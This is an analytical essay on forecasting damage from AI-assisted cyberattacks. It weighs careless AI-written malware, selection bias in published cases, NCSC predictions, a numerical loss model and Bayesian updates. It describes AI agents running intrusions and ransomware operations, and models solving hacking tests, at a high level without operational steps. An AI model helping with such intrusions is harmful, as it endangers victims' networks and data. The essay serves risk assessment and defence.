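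Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a network, a 90% chance of getting a program to run there, a 50% chance of spreading to other machines and an 80% chance of locking the files. The whole attack then has a 3.6% chance of succeeding. If a flawed AI-written program runs only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 2.4%. But if AI also helps the attacker write better phishing emails, and the chance of getting in rises from 10% to 15%, the chance of success returns to 3.6%. An analyst who examined only the program would wrongly conclude that AI had made the attack less likely to succeed.

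The same mistake can also raise one forecast and lower another. When ransomware destroys its own key, paying no longer gets the files back. Forecasts of victims' losses should therefore rise, while forecasts of criminals' income should fall because victims who find out have no reason to pay.

A bad program may even be a reason to worry about the number of attackers. If its author couldn't have written any malware without AI, the program is evidence that AI has added a new attacker. It is very weak evidence about the number of attacks, since one file doesn't show how often anyone used it.

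### The sceptical argument

Sceptics about AI misuse can argue that known AI-written malware is careless, that the known cases are typical of AI-written malware in general, that carelessness makes attacks fail, and that these things will stay true. If they are right, forecasters should expect AI to add little harm.

Most of the AI-written malware in the published cases is careless. VoidLink is the obvious exception, since its code passed for the work of an expert team, but it is only one toolkit. A bigger problem for the view that AI mainly adds mistakes is that human-written malware is often careless too. To support that view, AI-written malware would have to be worse than what the same people would otherwise have used, and few cases allow that comparison.

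The claim that known cases are typical is the weakest part of the argument, because analysts often recognise AI-written code by its mistakes. An AI company's records could provide evidence that doesn't depend on sloppy code. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds (560) had used Claude to develop malware. But the study covers what people asked for, not whether their programs worked. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured the busiest or least guarded users.

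Carelessness makes some attacks fail, as it did when AI agents fell for Tracebit's traps. But most organisations probably don't have such traps, and noisy agents have broken into many real networks. Other mistakes, such as telltale comments, hurt the attacker only much later, if at all.

The carelessness also probably won't last. Newer models write more reliable code, and JADEPUFFER's operator soon had ransomware with recoverable keys. Some of the carelessness is the user's, since someone who never reads the code will miss errors whichever model wrote it, but a better model will make fewer of them.

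The argument needs all four claims to be true. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument only a 24% chance of being sound. Even if the argument fails, AI could still add little harm for other reasons, such as victims refusing to pay.

### The alarmed argument

The opposite argument is that AI models do extremely well on hacking tests, attackers can get those models, and what works in a test will work in a real attack.

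The test results are strong, but the simulated company network that OpenAI's models beat in December 2026 had no defenders. GPT-6 Astra also solved none of Irregular's "elite" challenges on real products. An alarmed forecaster can reply that many real networks are poorly defended too.

Attackers can certainly get strong models. AI companies ban the attackers they notice, but usually after those attackers have had some use of the model. Attackers can also steal access. Richard Emerson of Unit 42 describes criminals who take customers' login details for AI services and leave the customers with bills that can run to millions of dollars. But the December test measured the very strongest models without safeguards, and it's less clear that attackers can get those. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive.

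The claim that success in tests carries over to real attacks is the hardest to support. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts (6.5%) had used Claude for moving between machines inside a network, although this is a normal part of a serious attack. If models were as useful to real attackers as they are in tests, one might expect more attackers to ask for this kind of help.

However, the attackers' requests changed during the study. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 for the risk that AI added. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, and attackers increasingly wanted help with live intrusions. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the score doesn't count successful attacks. The alleged ringleader in Seoul is better evidence that AI help leads to more successful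 attacks, because his break-ins multiplied after he adopted AI agents, but this is only one case.

Even if ability shown in tests carries over to real attacks, losses may not grow in proportion to the number of break-ins, because the extra victims may be small organisations, as they may have been in Seoul.

Both arguments have a similar weakness, because sceptics working from malware files and alarmed forecasters working from test scores all have to infer how many real attacks succeed.

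### Britain's official forecasts

Some forecasts about AI from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are now old enough to compare with later events. The NCSC uses a probability scale shared by British government analysts, on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. That period is over, but the prediction is hard to score because it is about AI's effect, and the total number of attacks can rise for other reasons or fall even if AI adds to it.

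The NCSC's attack counts don't settle how much weight forecasts should give these cases, because they don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest and they depend on victims coming forward. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, the agency recorded 1,831 reported attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. It helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. It also found that most successful attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and unpatched software.

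The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, has more specific predictions:

| Prediction | Agency's wording | Events up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises the volume and impact of intrusions, mostly by improving existing methods | Highly likely | Fits most published cases, but nobody has measured the total effect |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to work at scale and avoid detection | Highly likely | Artex users worked at scale, but often noisily |
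| Somebody develops fully automated, advanced attacks that run from start to finish | Unlikely | Models managed it on an undefended simulated network. JADEPUFFER is a candidate among real attacks, but a person was probably directing it |
| Novices gain, "from a low base" | Stated without a probability | Probably too cautious, since an agent with simple instructions solved all of RAND's challenges |

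Most of the agency's forecast has held up fairly well. It expected faster and more numerous versions of familiar attacks, which is roughly what investigators have reported. It seems to have underestimated how soon AI could carry out a whole attack without an expert, but it did warn that "technical surprise is likely". It also gave full automation a chance of perhaps 30%, and events with that probability happen quite often.

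In November 2026 the NCSC made a prediction that should be easier to check, because one attack would confirm it. The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* reports that the agency thinks a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on the country's critical infrastructure is highly likely by 2028. But this could come true without AI making any attacker more capable. As an invented example, suppose that criminals would carry out ten ransomware attacks on infrastructure by then with or without AI, and that 20% of ransomware contains some AI-written code. The chance that at least one attack involves such code is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, which is already "highly likely". A stricter definition of "AI-powered", such as malware that consults a model while it runs, would make the prediction a stronger claim.

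A second forecast depends even less on the quality of malware. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The attacks that Microsoft has linked to Artex suggest something like this has begun.

The NCSC's tone changed on 1 December 2026, when it responded to the simulated-network result with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the NCSC wants them to install fixes within hours. The NCSC gave this advice in response to a test of what models can do, not to any AI-written malware.

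### An international report and a numerical model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks for governments. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the report found that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were actively using AI. But TechInformed quotes the report as stating that fully autonomous attacks from start to finish "have not been reported".

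This summarized the evidence and was not a forecast, although readers could easily take it as reassurance about the future. Five months later, Sysdig described JADEPUFFER's agent. Whether its attack counts as fully autonomous depends on how much the person behind it did. More usefully, Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, told TechInformed that attackers don't need full autonomy to benefit from AI, because they already use it to find flaws and develop exploits.

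Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and estimated yearly losses for each using the same four factors as the earlier formula for expected harm. They first estimated the factors for attackers with little or no help from AI, then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

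Nine human experts gave estimates for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, then discussed and revised their estimates. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

With the best models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for top-level state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation for the two declines was that AI tools would cause "operational friction" and might mislead their users. That explanation is a language model's guess rather than an observation of attackers, though it agrees with Selena Larson's view that AI has made many attacks less effective.

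Part of the fall also came from the method. The researchers calculated the average of an uncertain quantity, such as the number of attackers, like this:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 attackers but could be anything from 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8. The expert has become more confident without expecting AI to hinder anybody. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates.

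Human experts and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, and the humans expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The human estimates may not be reliable either, since one expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI estimate, perhaps because they had overlooked it. Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrative and not a forecast, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

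Nobody has published the counts needed to test the model, but the Seoul case provides a little evidence. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts predicted that more attempts would require more infrastructure and attract the police. The surge in the alleged ringleader's break-ins suggests that more attempts mattered a great deal in his case, although the police did catch him.

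The model's starting point is also out of date. The researchers modelled a second scenario, in which AI could reliably do every task in both tests, and found much higher expected losses. After a year of progress, this scenario is probably closer to the present than their October 2025 one.

### How other AI forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most other forecasters had predicted less than he did.

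This is a good reason to distrust a malware forecast that assumes models will stay about as good as they are now. But these are forecasts of capability, and Todd doesn't score any forecasts of harm from cyberattacks.

His other results suggest that forecasters can badly underestimate what AI can do and still be more accurate about its use and economic effects. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a smaller miss than on capabilities. Most also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

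Harm from malware could follow the same pattern, with test scores rising much faster than losses. Or it might come faster than effects on the economy, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new tool. Todd's record can't show which is more likely. It supports raising forecasts of attackers' capabilities, and raising forecasts of losses by less.

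### A worked update

Take a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that AI is greatly increasing the number of successful attacks and a 50% chance that it is having little effect. All the numbers in this example are invented. New evidence should change the forecaster's odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the effect is large / chance of the evidence if it is small)

Suppose that 40% of AI-assisted operations are careless if AI's effect on attackers' capability is large, and 80% if it is small. If analysts published a random sample of cases, one careless case would halve the odds of a large effect, lowering its probability from 50% to 33%.

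But analysts don't publish a random sample. If they recognise AI ten times as easily in careless operations, as in the earlier selection example, then 87% of published cases would be careless even with a large effect, and 98% with a small one. Because a careless case is likely either way, reading about one should lower the forecaster's probability of a large effect only from 50% to 47%.

Now suppose researchers follow the same 1,000 organisations for two years, count break-ins the same way throughout, and find that successful attacks rose by half. The forecaster thinks this rise has a 60% chance if AI's effect is large, and still a 15% chance if the effect is small, because attacks can rise for other reasons. This finding should raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a large effect from 50% to 80%. If the researchers found no rise, the forecaster should lower that estimate a lot.

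| Evidence | Chance if effect is large | Chance if effect is small | Ratio | Chance of a large effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next published case is careless | 87% | 98% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Successful attacks rise by half | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| Successful attacks don't rise | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 17% |

Small updates from many careless cases add up, but more cases can't correct for a bias whose size the forecaster doesn't know. Ten careless cases in a row would lower the chance from 50% to 24% only if the forecaster were sure that analysts recognise AI ten times as easily in careless operations as in careful ones. If the ratio were fifty to one, the same ten cases would lower it only to 44%.

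The example also favours the sceptic because it assumes that a large effect means less carelessness. If AI mainly brings in novices, a large effect would mean more carelessness, and each careless attack should make the forecaster slightly more worried.

### How quickly the evidence ages

Forecasters should also consider how old the evidence is. The telemetry (data that security products send back) behind Unit 42's count of AI-related malware was 17 months old by early December 2026. Anyone who uses it to predict attacks at the end of 2027 is assuming that little changes in the 30 months after it was collected.

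Models can improve a lot in much less time than that. According to Murray and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the tasks in Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60%. Anthropic released these models about seven months apart, in February and September 2025. Unit 42's telemetry therefore ends before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, and that model is now more than a year old.

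Accurate statements can quickly become misleading. In February 2026, Google reported that it hadn't yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI, based on data from the last quarter of 2025. By November, it was writing about attackers' use of agents crossing a significant threshold. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 was more careful, calling his team's finding of no meaningful shift a "temporal assessment" that would probably change as more attackers adopted AI.

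One simple way to allow for age is to give old evidence less weight:

weight = 0.5^(age in months / half-life in months)

If evidence about attackers' abilities lost half its weight every eight months, evidence as old as Unit 42's would keep about 23% of its weight. The eight-month figure is only an illustration. It matches the time between the first AI success on the AI Security Institute's small test network and the results on its much harder one.

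Reducing the weight isn't quite enough, however, because models have improved. A forecaster who has only old data on how often AI-written programs fail should also expect the current failure rate to be lower. On a related point, Todd argues that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. By that measure, a model that solves 2% of a test's tasks is only five doublings away from solving 64%.

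Claims that AI can't do something go out of date faster than other evidence. A confirmed case in which an attacker did something with AI remains proof that it was possible, although defenders may since have blocked the method. Facts about people and organisations probably stay true longest. For example, attackers were logging in with stolen passwords before they had AI, and better models won't by themselves make victims more willing to pay.

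Not all attackers use the newest models, so evidence from these cases goes out of date more slowly than it otherwise would. How outdated it is depends on the difference between the models attackers used when investigators collected it and the models they will use during the forecast period. Analysts who have only the finished program usually can't tell which model the attacker used, so forecasters often have to guess how outdated the evidence is.
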